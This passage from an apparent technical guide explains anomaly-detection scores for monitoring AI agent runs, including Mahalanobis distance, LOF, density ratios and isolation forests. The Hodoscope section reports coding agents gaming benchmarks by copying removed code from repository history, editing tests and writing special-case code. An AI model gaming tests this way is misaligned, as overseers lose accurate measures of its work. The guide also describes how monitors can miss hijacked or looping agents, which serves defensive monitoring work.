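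Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in low-variance directions, while Ren and colleagues found noise in the same kind of direction. The results probably differ because of the test sets. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared CIFAR photographs with house numbers, which differ even in basic visual properties, whereas Ren and colleagues compared two CIFAR collections that share those properties. A hijacked trace could resemble the CIFAR case if the attacker redirects the agent to another routine task, or the house numbers if the trace breaks a relationship that every normal trace obeys.

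Relative distance can miss a broken relationship entirely. Suppose the shop records how many refunds go to an account the customer has never used, and this number is almost always zero for every type of task. Its mean and variance are then the same in each class as in the background. If it is also uncorrelated with the other features, it contributes nothing to the relative distance, however many such refunds the trace contains. The plain distance would flag these refunds, so an operator who adopts the relative distance should also compute the plain one.

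The correction also needs more than one class, because with a single class $D_k^2$ and $D_0^2$ are identical. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) solved this for models that summarise or translate text. They averaged the activations over all tokens in each text, then fitted one distribution to the model's own subject area and the background distribution to a broad collection of web text. For a model trained to summarise BBC articles, the relative distance raised AUROC on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles from 0.651 to 0.828.

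On a translation model given legal text, however, subtracting the background lowered AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389, so legal texts tended to score as more normal than the normal texts. Every method did badly on the legal texts, possibly because they shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did.

Relative Mahalanobis distance is the closest tested precedent for scoring traces. A company could fit $D_k^2$ to its support agent's traces and $D_0^2$ to traces from all its agents. The score would then measure whether a trace is more unusual for a support agent than for agents in general. Both fits have to use the same features, so the score works better with text embeddings or general summaries such as run length than with counts of tools that only one agent has.

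### Vectors of very different lengths

The Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of this difference to the length of the feature vectors. In many dimensions, normally distributed vectors have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

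Real feature vectors from the SwinV2-B image classifier varied widely within and between classes and had heavy tails. Scores rose with vector length, whether or not the image was unlike the training data. Black and other single-colour images, which should be easy to detect, often passed as normal because they barely activate the network. The classes also differed in spread, which violates the assumption that they share a covariance matrix.

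The fix is to divide every feature vector by its own length before computing the averages, the covariance matrix and the distance. Müller and Hein set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images and counted the foreign images that the score missed. (They call this a false-positive rate, because they treat normal images as the positives.)

| | Plain distance | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
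| SwinV2-B, foreign images missed | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| Average of 44 classifiers, foreign images missed | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B, artificial image types it failed to detect reliably | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

Normalising the vectors helped 41 of the 44 classifiers, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved vector lengths. One classifier, whose misses fell from 95.5% to 44.5%, accounts for about a point of the average gain. In the same comparison, relative distance missed 41.8% on average, hardly fewer than plain distance. With normalised vectors, relative distance missed 38.9% and plain distance 34.9%. *MahaVar* (2026), a later refinement that also uses how much an image's distances vary across classes, likewise works best on normalised vectors.

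Dividing tool counts by length would hide the number of order lookups, which the shop needs to see. A trace with one lookup and a trace with forty would both become (1, 0, 0, 0).

Text embeddings are more suitable, but their average over a trace's steps can vary in length even if the embedding model returns vectors of length one, as some do. If a trace repeats the same step 36 times, the average also has length one, whereas if its 36 steps have nothing in common, so that their vectors are at right angles, the average has length one-sixth. The length therefore indicates how repetitive the trace is. Normalising the average would discard this sign of a loop, but the operator can keep the original length as an additional feature.

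### Several clusters

An image classifier's features can be averaged separately for each class, but text generators usually have no classes. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) argues that a single average is wrong for text generators. It plots the features of translation models in two dimensions and finds several separate clusters, none of which the overall average describes well. It proposes a score that uses the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. One version averages these probabilities over the whole output and finds the most similar average in the reference set. Another measures how far the probabilities are from uniform and needs no reference set.

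| What changed from the reference data | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, best proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as Catalan given to a Spanish model | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Subject matter, such as medical text | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Type of dialogue | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| German given to a general language model not trained on it | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The last column takes the best of four variants in each row, which favours the proposal. On changes of language, the Mahalanobis distance beat both variants that use a reference set. The plot shows that the clusters exist, but Darrin and colleagues did not fit a separate average to each one, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall the clusters cause. Their alternative also needs token probabilities, which an operator who rents a model may not receive.

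Their experiment also shows that a high distance doesn't necessarily mean a bad translation. When the subject matter changed, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 63% of the unfamiliar sentences. The sentences it didn't flag had an average translation quality of 43.1 on a standard scale, compared with 43.3 for all the unfamiliar sentences, so the model had translated the flagged sentences about as well as the rest.

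The shop's delivery questions and supplier claims form the same kind of clusters. Giving each task its own average, with the shared standard deviation of 2.9, raises the $D^2$ of a trace with 12 tool calls from 0 to 9.5. Image detectors use the smallest distance to any class average because they don't know the class of a new image. Here, that rule would miss a delivery question that takes 21 calls, which scores 0 because 21 is the average for supplier claims. But a company often knows the task before the run starts, for example from the customer's form. The operator should then measure the distance to that task's average only, which gives this trace a score of 38.

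Without such labels, a clustering algorithm can group the reference traces. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested fitting a separate covariance matrix to each cluster, using features from language models. On most of the larger models, this did worse than simpler distances to the same cluster centres. It usually did best with the strongest correction for unreliable covariance estimates, which suggests that the clusters held too little data. Sharing one matrix across clusters, or ignoring correlations within them, is safer until each cluster has many traces.

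### Use on agent runs

Most evidence for these repairs comes from images and text. On agent runs, researchers have mainly tried the plain distance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it as a baseline alongside isolation forests, fitting it only to healthy runs. Naagarajan and Streif tested the version that ignores correlations. Their comparison of single-domain and combined runs supports using separate reference sets for text embeddings, but it didn't test several averages within one detector.

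*VLA-FAIL* (2026), on robots controlled by neural networks, also recommends the plain Mahalanobis distance as a default, computed separately for each token. The distance needed no extra training and took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 and 183 minutes for two learned alternatives. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for agents trained by trial and error, includes the distance among its standard detectors and lists covariance estimation and the elliptical shape as the distance's main limitations.

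The distance can also supplement a detector trained on known misbehaviour. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a safety classifier's average recall rose by 7 percentage points when it was combined with the distance and a measure of how surprising the text is, but no method reached 20% on deception in function calls.

The features in *AgentAssay* (2026) come closest to the behavioural summaries an operator would use. The paper describes agent runs with 20 to 40 features and uses Mahalanobis distance to compare two versions of an agent, rather than to score single traces. In preliminary experiments, the features had an effective dimension of 3 to 8, so a few directions held most of the variation.

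With 30 features, most of a normal trace's $D^2$ comes from directions in which the agent's behaviour hardly varies. The five directions with the most variance contribute on average 5 of its 30 points, and the other 25 directions contribute 25. These low-variance directions could contain broken relationships, like the trace with many calls and few tokens, or mostly rounding and logging noise. An operator can check by computing the two parts of $D^2$ separately on a few known bad traces. Even without bad traces, listing the largest terms $l_i^2/\lambda_i$ for each alert shows a reviewer which combination of features caused it.

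## Neighbour distance and density scores

The Mahalanobis distance needs an average and a covariance matrix for each cluster, so the operator has to know what the clusters are. Neighbour scores use the reference traces directly, measuring how far a new trace lies from the closest ones, so the reference set can have any shape.

The simplest of these scores is the distance to the $k$-th nearest reference trace. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) proposed ranking points by this distance and treating the highest-ranked as outliers. With $k=1$, a single bad trace in the reference set makes every later copy of it look normal, while with $k=10$ it takes ten such traces. But a large $k$ raises the scores of legitimate tasks that occur fewer than $k$ times in the reference set.

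Neighbour distance amounts to an estimate of density. If the $k$-th of $n$ reference traces lies at distance $r_k(x)$, then a ball of that radius around $x$ holds a share $k/n$ of them, and the density is roughly

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n\,c_d\,r_k(x)^d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A longer distance means a lower density. The features still need scaling, and with very many of them all distances become nearly equal.

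### The local outlier factor

Plain neighbour distance works badly when some clusters are tight and others loose. Suppose the reference set contains five delivery questions that took 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 seconds, and five supplier claims that took 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 seconds. With $k=2$, a new delivery question that took 20 seconds scores 7 (its distance from the 13-second trace), and a new supplier claim that took 190 seconds scores 30.

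This ranking is backwards. The supplier claim is only 10 seconds longer than one in the reference set, where gaps of 20 seconds between supplier claims are normal. The delivery question is 6 seconds outside a cluster only 4 seconds wide. No threshold fixes this, because one low enough to flag the delivery question would also flag all the reference supplier claims, which are 20 to 40 seconds from their second neighbours.

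Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues described this problem in *LOF* (2000) and proposed the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has three steps.

1. **Reachability distance.** The reachability distance from a trace $p$ to a neighbour $o$ is the actual distance $d(p,o)$ or the distance from $o$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, whichever is larger. The 190-second trace is 10 seconds from the 180-second one, whose second neighbour is 40 seconds away, so the reachability distance is 40. This stops a chance near-match from making a sparse region look dense.
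2. **Local density.** The local reachability density of $p$, written $\text{lrd}(p)$, is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $p$ to its $k$ neighbours. For the 20-second trace the two distances are 6 and 7, so the density is 1/6.5.
3. **Ratio.** The local outlier factor (LOF) is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of $p$:

$$\text{LOF}(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\text{lrd}(o)}{\text{lrd}(p)},$$

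where $N_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours.

| New trace | Distance to second neighbour | Average reachability distance | The same average for each of its neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery question, 20 s | 7 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Supplier claim, 190 s | 30 | 35 | 30 | 1.2 |

LOF reverses the ranking. It stays close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster, however tight or loose the cluster is. Breunig and colleagues prove that if the largest reachability distance in a cluster exceeds the smallest by 10%, LOF for these points lies between 0.91 and 1.1.

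Because LOF is a ratio of densities, a harmless run of 10.5 seconds gets a very high score if a scheduled job otherwise always takes between 10.0 and 10.1 seconds. Tool counts cause a worse problem because hundreds of traces may have exactly the same vector, such as (1, 1, 1, 0) for the broken kettle. A trace with at least $k$ duplicates has an average distance of zero and an infinite density, so any slightly different trace nearby can get an infinite LOF. Breunig and colleagues suggest widening the neighbourhood until it contains $k$ different positions. This removes the infinities, but the score no longer reflects how common each exact pattern is. LOF therefore suits durations and embeddings better than raw counts.

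### Neighbours in neural-network features

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied the old method of neighbour distance to the features of image classifiers. They divided each feature vector by its length and used the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image as the score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images. Neighbour distance missed 38.5% of foreign images, while a Mahalanobis score on the same network missed 63.2%.

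That network was trained contrastively, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. With an ordinary classifier, neighbour distance missed 54.7% of foreign images, only slightly fewer than the 56.5% missed by the confidence score ODIN. Normalising the vectors made an even bigger difference, cutting the share missed by 61 percentage points. Normal images had longer vectors than foreign ones, so without normalisation two normal images could lie far apart.

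Neighbour distance's advantage over Mahalanobis distance was also uneven. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, neighbour distance missed 29.2% of anomalies on average and Mahalanobis distance missed 37.9%. Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five foreign collections, but it had a worse average because it missed 68% and 84% of the other two. Neighbour distance was more consistent, which is very useful to an operator who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like. On the contrastive features, LOF missed 40.1% and plain neighbour distance missed 11.1%. Perhaps contrastive training had left the classes about equally tight, so LOF had few density differences to correct.

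Later comparisons mostly put neighbour distance near the top. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) gives it an average AUROC of 0.922 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, against 0.914 for relative Mahalanobis distance and 0.879 for plain Mahalanobis distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that neighbour distance did best in a standard comparison of scores that need no retraining, but that the paper's own combined score does better in most cases. In *OODD* (2025), a method that updates a dictionary of examples during testing reached 0.936 on images very unlike CIFAR-100, compared with 0.824 for neighbour distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) favours a multi-scale Mahalanobis distance. The differences between the simple scores are small enough that operators should try at least two on their own traces.

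*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) points out that neighbour scores also have to store the reference set. A month of the example company's traces, 150,000 vectors of 3,840 numbers each, takes about 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, reduced $k$ in proportion, and missed 39.2% of foreign images, compared with 38.5% using the full set. But ImageNet has about the same number of images in every class. A legitimate task that makes up 0.1% of the company's traces would have only one or two examples in a 1% sample, and new traces of that task would score as novel.

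### Explicit density models

A density model gives $p(x)$ a formula, and the novelty score is $-\log p(x)$. The most direct version, a kernel density estimate, puts a small bell curve $K_h$ of width $h$ on every reference trace and averages them:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(x-x_i).$$

The whole reference set usually shares one width, so tight and loose clusters cause the same difficulty as before. A width of 1 second suits the delivery questions above, but it turns the supplier claims into five spikes with almost no density between them.

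A Gaussian mixture uses a few large bell curves, each with its own average, covariance matrix and weight, so clusters can have different spreads. With the shared standard deviation in the previous section, a delivery question with 9 tool calls looked less unusual than a supplier claim with 29. An equally weighted mixture with separate standard deviations has a density of 0.00055 at 9 calls and 0.0067 at 29, so the delivery question now looks more unusual, with a density about 12 times lower. Nearly all of the density at 9 calls comes from the supplier-claim curve, so knowing the task still helps. Each curve also needs enough traces to estimate its covariance matrix.

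Normalising flows can model data with thousands of dimensions. A flow is a neural network that maps each input $x$ to a point $z=f(x)$ and can be run backwards. Training adjusts it until the mapped data follow a standard Gaussian as closely as possible. The density of an input is then

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is the Gaussian density at the mapped point. The second corrects for how much the network stretches or compresses space around $x$. Many flows keep the second term easy to compute by using layers that copy half of the numbers unchanged and use them to compute the scale and shift for the other half.

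### Higher likelihood for foreign data

A density model can give foreign data a higher density than new data of the kind it was trained on, even though a good model should give foreign data a low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

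Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, as did Glow when trained on faces or ImageNet. The reverse did not happen when a flow was trained on house numbers, since it gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the stretching term, which accounted for most of the difference, but flows with a constant stretching term behaved the same way. They instead traced the effect to the variances of the two collections. House-number images vary less from pixel to pixel, which makes them easier to predict.

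Traces probably have an equivalent. If an agent is stuck in a loop and repeats the same call, a model that predicts each step from the previous ones will soon predict the repeats with high confidence. It could then assign the looping trace a higher likelihood per step than a normal trace.

### Density depends on the units

One response is to blame the models and train better ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even an exact density would not settle which inputs are anomalous. A density is probability per unit of volume, and rewriting the data in other units changes the volumes. If $f$ is a reversible change of representation, then

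$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Changing the scale of a feature can reverse which traces look more normal, even when the densities are exact. Suppose a tool returns 10 to 100 characters in 10% of an agent's traces and 1,000 to 100,000 in the other 90%. The average density per character is 0.1/90, or 0.0011, in the first range and 0.9/99,000, or 0.000009, in the second, so the short outputs look about 120 times more normal even though they are rarer. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the first range is one unit wide and the second is two, so the average densities are 0.10 and 0.45, and the long outputs look 4.5 times more normal.

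Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom has almost no limit. A reversible change to a single coordinate can make the density follow practically any ranking of the inputs. Another change makes the density equal everywhere, so it can't rank inputs at all. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, as flows do with their Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions a local rotation can swap a normal point with an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

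Le Lan and Dinh derive this from the principle that an ideal detector with unlimited data should give the same result in every reversible representation. One can reject this principle because nobody would use most of the transformations in the proofs. An operator who takes logarithms, for example, chooses them because doubling an output's length seems more meaningful than adding a character. But that choice is a judgement about which differences matter, and Le Lan and Dinh object that users of density scores leave such judgements unstated. Other researchers blame model error instead. They assume that normal and foreign data never overlap, in which case a perfect model would give foreign data a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest noise makes the two overlap.

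The same argument applies to neighbour distance. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding the neighbour distance matches the estimated optimal rule if foreign inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region. But whether that assumption holds also depends on the units. LOF is less sensitive to them because its ratio stays the same when a whole neighbourhood is stretched equally in all directions.

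The formula covers only continuous data, while tool calls are discrete. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary categories have a similar effect in discrete data. If the shop replaces its refund tool with separate tools for card and bank refunds, each new tool has a lower probability than the original, although the agent is doing the same work.

### Typicality and likelihood ratios

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. A Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in many dimensions almost no samples fall there. For 30 normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 30, and fewer than one normal trace in ten million has a value below 5. A score that flags only low likelihood would still rank such a trace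 among the most ordinary.

The typicality test takes a batch of inputs, averages $-\log p(x)$ and compares the result with the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and about 1% of normal batches flagged, it detected 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. It detected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A flow trained on faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same range of likelihoods as the faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them. The test also needs batches, which is a drawback for an operator who wants a verdict on each trace, although a batch could consist of one account's sessions. Typicality also depends on the representation, because every input is typical in a representation where the density is equal everywhere.

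Dividing by a second density does remove the dependence on units. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score an input by

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is a background model and a low value indicates foreign data. They train the background model on the same data after randomly replacing some of the characters or pixel values, typically 10 to 20% of them. The damage destroys meaningful patterns but keeps general statistics, which then cancel in the ratio.

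Ren and colleagues developed the method for bacterial DNA, where the likelihood depended heavily on how many letters in a sequence were G or C. The ratio raised AUROC for unknown bacteria from 0.626 to 0.755, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.525. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931. The results depend on the amount of damage and other settings, which Ren and colleagues tuned on a different kind of foreign data, such as greyscale versions of the photographs. They show that simulated foreign data can also be used for tuning, which would suit an operator with no recorded attacks.

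Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the same idea with Gaussians. In the output-size example, suppose that across all the company's agents 50% of traces return 10 to 100 characters and 20% return 1,000 to 100,000, with the same spread within each range as this agent's traces. The density ratios are then 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for short outputs and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for long ones, so short outputs are unusual for this agent compared with the others. The ratios are the same in characters or logarithms because the widths of the ranges cancel. The choice of background is still a judgement, and a different set of agents would give different ratios. Le Lan and Dinh call this choice an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed.

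The problem remains open in 2026. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that generative models still do worse at this task than dedicated discriminative models. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that ratios, typicality tests and several related fixes all reduce the model to one or a few numbers and discard everything else it has learned. For traces, a density model is easiest to justify when it uses a few features whose scales the operator has chosen deliberately, or when its score is a ratio to a background of other agents' traces.

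### Comparing groups of runs with Hodoscope

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares densities between groups of agent runs, such as runs of different models on the same tasks. The tool works on single actions, so it avoids the averaging that kept the pooled detectors in *Trajectory Guard* below an F1 of 0.70.

A language model first summarises each tool call in two short lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out file names and other details of the task. An embedding model turns the summary into 3,072 numbers, and a projection method called t-SNE places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map. The tool then computes a kernel density estimate $\hat f_g$ for each of the $K$ groups and, at every point $p$ of the map, the difference

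$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Red marks the regions of the map where group $g$ is denser than the others. Hodoscope also produces a list of actions for a reviewer to read. The list favours actions in those regions but spreads out the choices, so that the reviewer doesn't read many versions of the same action.

Zhong and colleagues tried it on three coding benchmarks. In one of them, Commit0, agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers removed from a software project. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, showed a distinctive cluster of commands that browse the project's history. The original code was still in that history, and the agent was copying it. Nobody had reported this before. After the maintainers fixed this, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 to 13 points each.

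The other two cases were already known. ImpossibleBench sets tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's runs there with its runs on the ordinary versions revealed several kinds of cheating, including edited tests and code written for special cases. On SWE-bench, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had looked up future fixes in the project history. The commands it used for this made up 79 of its 4,006 actions but formed a visible cluster.

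The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that clearly misbehave | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison of groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |

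Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and summarising the actions mattered most on SWE-bench. An alternative that ranked actions by how poorly they fitted the other groups' clusters needed 4, 20 and 87 actions, even with settings chosen using the answers. It picked up isolated oddities, whereas one group cheated in the same way many times. All these figures assume that the reviewer is already looking at the misbehaving group.

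Hodoscope leaves the verdict to a human reviewer, who opens a few actions from a red region, reads the original tool calls and decides whether they are misconduct or just a different way of working. In each of the three cases, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and reviewed at most 12 actions. They chose a human reviewer because a language model may not recognise a new trick. Claude Opus 4.6 described the search through project history as "a routine investigation step" until they told it about the exploit.

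The reviewer's findings can be added to an automated judge's instructions, with mixed results. Adding six examples from ImpossibleBench raised GPT-4o-mini's AUROC from 0.619 to 0.684, but lowered that of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini from 0.967 to 0.926. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it focus narrowly on the kinds of cheating they described.

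Processing the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35, mostly for the summaries. At that price, a company with 5,000 traces a day and 12 calls per trace would pay about $180 a day, or less if its tool outputs are shorter than the 11,000 characters of a typical coding action. Cheaper models found the first case almost as quickly, after 2, 2 and 4 actions.

The shop could use the method to compare its agent's actions before and after a model update. If both versions skip the 30-day check equally often, the comparison won't reveal the problem. The ten hijacked sessions a day in the earlier example might not form a visible cluster either, since Zhong and colleagues warn that behaviour confined to very few runs may not show up on the map. A novelty score on single traces is better suited to finding those sessions.

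## Isolation forests

Isolation forests, which Liu, Ting and Zhou proposed in 2008, score a trace by the number of random cuts needed to separate it from the rest. A trace in an empty region usually needs fewer cuts than one in the middle of a cluster. Unlike neighbour and density scores, isolation forests don't require the operator to choose a way to measure distance between traces.

### Building the trees and computing the score

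The software builds each tree from a small random sample of the reference set, by default 256 traces in the MathWorks version. It picks a random feature and a random cut value between that feature's lowest and highest values in the sample. Traces below the cut go to one side and the rest to the other. The software then cuts each side the same way until each trace is alone or has gone through eight cuts. Eight cuts would separate 256 traces if every cut split its group in half. A forest usually has about 100 trees.

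To score a new trace, the software passes it down every tree and counts the cuts along its path. If the path ends in a group of $m$ traces that the tree never separated, the software adds an estimate of the missing cuts, $c(m)$. The score is

$$s = 2^{-E[h]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $E[h]$ is the average depth over all trees, $n$ is the sample size and $H(i)$ is the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1i$. The quantity $c(n)$ is the average depth in a random tree of $n$ traces. For 256 traces, $H(255)$ is 6.12, so $c$ is 12.24 − 1.99 = 10.25. A trace with an average depth of 10.25 scores 0.5, and one with an average depth of 4 scores 0.76. The 0.76 is not a probability that the trace is bad. Dividing by $c(n)$ only puts forests with different sample sizes on one scale and doesn't change the ranking.

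Scoring a trace takes little compute, at most 800 comparisons with 100 trees, and the operator doesn't have to store the reference set. Multiplying a feature by a constant has no effect on the scores, because the cut values scale with it, but taking its logarithm does. If raw output sizes run from 300 to 300,000 characters, about half of the first cuts on that feature fall above 150,000, where there may be only a handful of traces.

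### Small samples and masking

Similar anomalies can hide one another, which is called masking. Suppose attackers hijack 10 of the company's 5,000 sessions a day in the same way, and nobody notices for a month. The reference set then contains 300 nearly identical bad traces among 150,000. A tree built on all 150,000 would need about 10.6 cuts on average to separate each bad trace from its 299 near-copies, so the bad traces would look ordinary.

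If similar hijacked traces make up 0.2% of traffic, a sample of 256 traces contains 0.5 of them on average, and about 91% of samples contain at most one. In trees built from those samples, a hijacked trace has no near-copies that would make it harder to isolate. However, traces from an equally rare legitimate task also tend to score high.

Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, measured the effect of sample size with a related method. On a mammography dataset with many nearly identical anomalies, AUROC was 0.836 with a single tree built on all the data, 0.859 with 256 points per tree and 0.914 with only four points per tree. On satellite data, the same settings gave 0.692, 0.677 and 0.611, possibly because small samples lost the overall shape of the data. The usual 256 is therefore a starting point, and an operator with a few known bad traces should try other sizes.

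### Traces that are odd only in combination

Each cut uses one feature, so the method works best when a single feature is enough to set an anomaly apart. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder) presents a related method based on a similar assumption, that relatively few attribute values distinguish an anomaly from most of the data. Even when one feature is enough, the forest has to cut on it, and with 30 features, a path of eight random cuts misses any given one about 76% of the time.

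Unusual combinations of values are harder to isolate. In the earlier example, tool calls and tokens were measured in standard deviations and had a correlation of 0.9, and the trace (1, −1) had a much larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2). But about 16% of reference traces have at least as many calls as (1, −1), and about 16% have as few tokens or fewer. Any single cut therefore leaves (1, −1) with at least about 41 of the 256 sampled traces, while a single cut can leave (2, 2) with only about six. Isolating (1, −1) takes well-placed cuts on both features.

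The problem is clearest when the correlation is perfect, as when calls and tokens rise together in equal steps across 256 reference traces. The trace with the most calls and the most tokens falls above every cut, and its expected depth, ignoring the limit of eight, is $H(255)$, or 6.12. A new trace with the most calls and the fewest tokens falls above every cut on calls and below every cut on tokens. Since each cut is equally likely to fall anywhere, the number of traces left on its side has the same distribution as before, and its expected depth is also 6.12. Both traces score 0.66, although the first is legitimate and the second breaks a relationship that holds across all the reference traces.

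An operator who expects such a relationship can add a feature for it, such as tokens per call. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1, −1) is about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean on a feature that measures the scaled difference between calls and tokens. Added features only help with relationships the operator has thought of.

### Cuts at an angle

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, found a related flaw by mapping the scores of simple two-dimensional data. The score should rise evenly in all directions away from a single round cluster, but the map showed bands of low scores extending from the cluster parallel to both axes. The vertical and horizontal cuts are concentrated around the cluster's values on each feature. Because they run across the whole map, they also divide the empty regions directly above, below and beside the cluster.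 A point in one of these regions takes more cuts to isolate, so it gets a more normal score.

With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed and produced "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there was no data. Suppose the shop's delivery questions take few tool calls with short outputs, while supplier claims take many calls with long outputs. If an agent hijacked during a delivery question exported customer records in a few calls, its trace would combine few calls with long outputs and fall in a ghost cluster.

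The extended forest cuts at random angles by drawing a random direction $\mathbf n$ and a random point $\mathbf p$ within the range of the data, then sending a trace $\mathbf x$ to one side if $(\mathbf x-\mathbf p)\cdot\mathbf n \le 0$. This removed the bands and the ghosts, and Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time.

| Data | Share of anomalies | AUROC, original forest | AUROC, extended forest |
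|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial clusters | 9% | 0.869 | 0.999 |
| Mammography | 2.3% | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Heart data (Cardio) | 9.6% | 0.888 | 0.915 |
| Satellite | 32% | 0.714 | 0.778 |
| Ionosphere | 36% | 0.850 | 0.913 |

Hariri and colleagues chose the artificial clusters to expose the flaw. The gains were smaller on the four real datasets in the table, and the two largest came from datasets where about a third of the points were anomalies, far higher than the rate of attacks on an agent. Hariri and colleagues also list a gain from 0.809 to 0.924 on forest-cover data, where 0.9% of the points were anomalies. But all the results in that row are identical to those for one of their artificial datasets, which suggests a copying error. Angled cuts also mix the features, so the operator has to scale them first. Hariri and colleagues expect the original forest to do best when one feature has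 a much wider range than the others.

### What theory says about the forest's preferences

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, studied which anomalies the method tends to find. They derived the exact expected depth for data with one feature, assuming that each tree uses all the data and has no depth limit. Sort the values and look at the gaps between neighbours. The expected depth of a value $x$ is

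$$\bar h(x) = \sum_k \frac{d_k}{\ell_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of gap $k$ and $\ell_k$ is the distance from $x$ to the far end of that gap. Take five traces that lasted 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30 seconds. The 30-second trace has an expected depth of 17/17 + 1/18 + 1/19 + 1/20 = 1.16, and the 12-second trace has one of 3.44.

In this example, the data used to build the trees included the unusual trace. A novelty detector's reference set usually has no such traces, which changes the result. Zheng and colleagues prove that a new value beyond the reference range gets the same depth as the nearest reference value. If the reference traces lasted 10, 11, 12 and 13 seconds, new traces of 30 and 3,000 seconds both have an expected depth of 1.83, the same as the 13-second trace, because no cut falls above 13 seconds. A new value inside a gap gets a depth between those of its two neighbours. So with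 one feature, no new trace can score higher than the most unusual reference trace.

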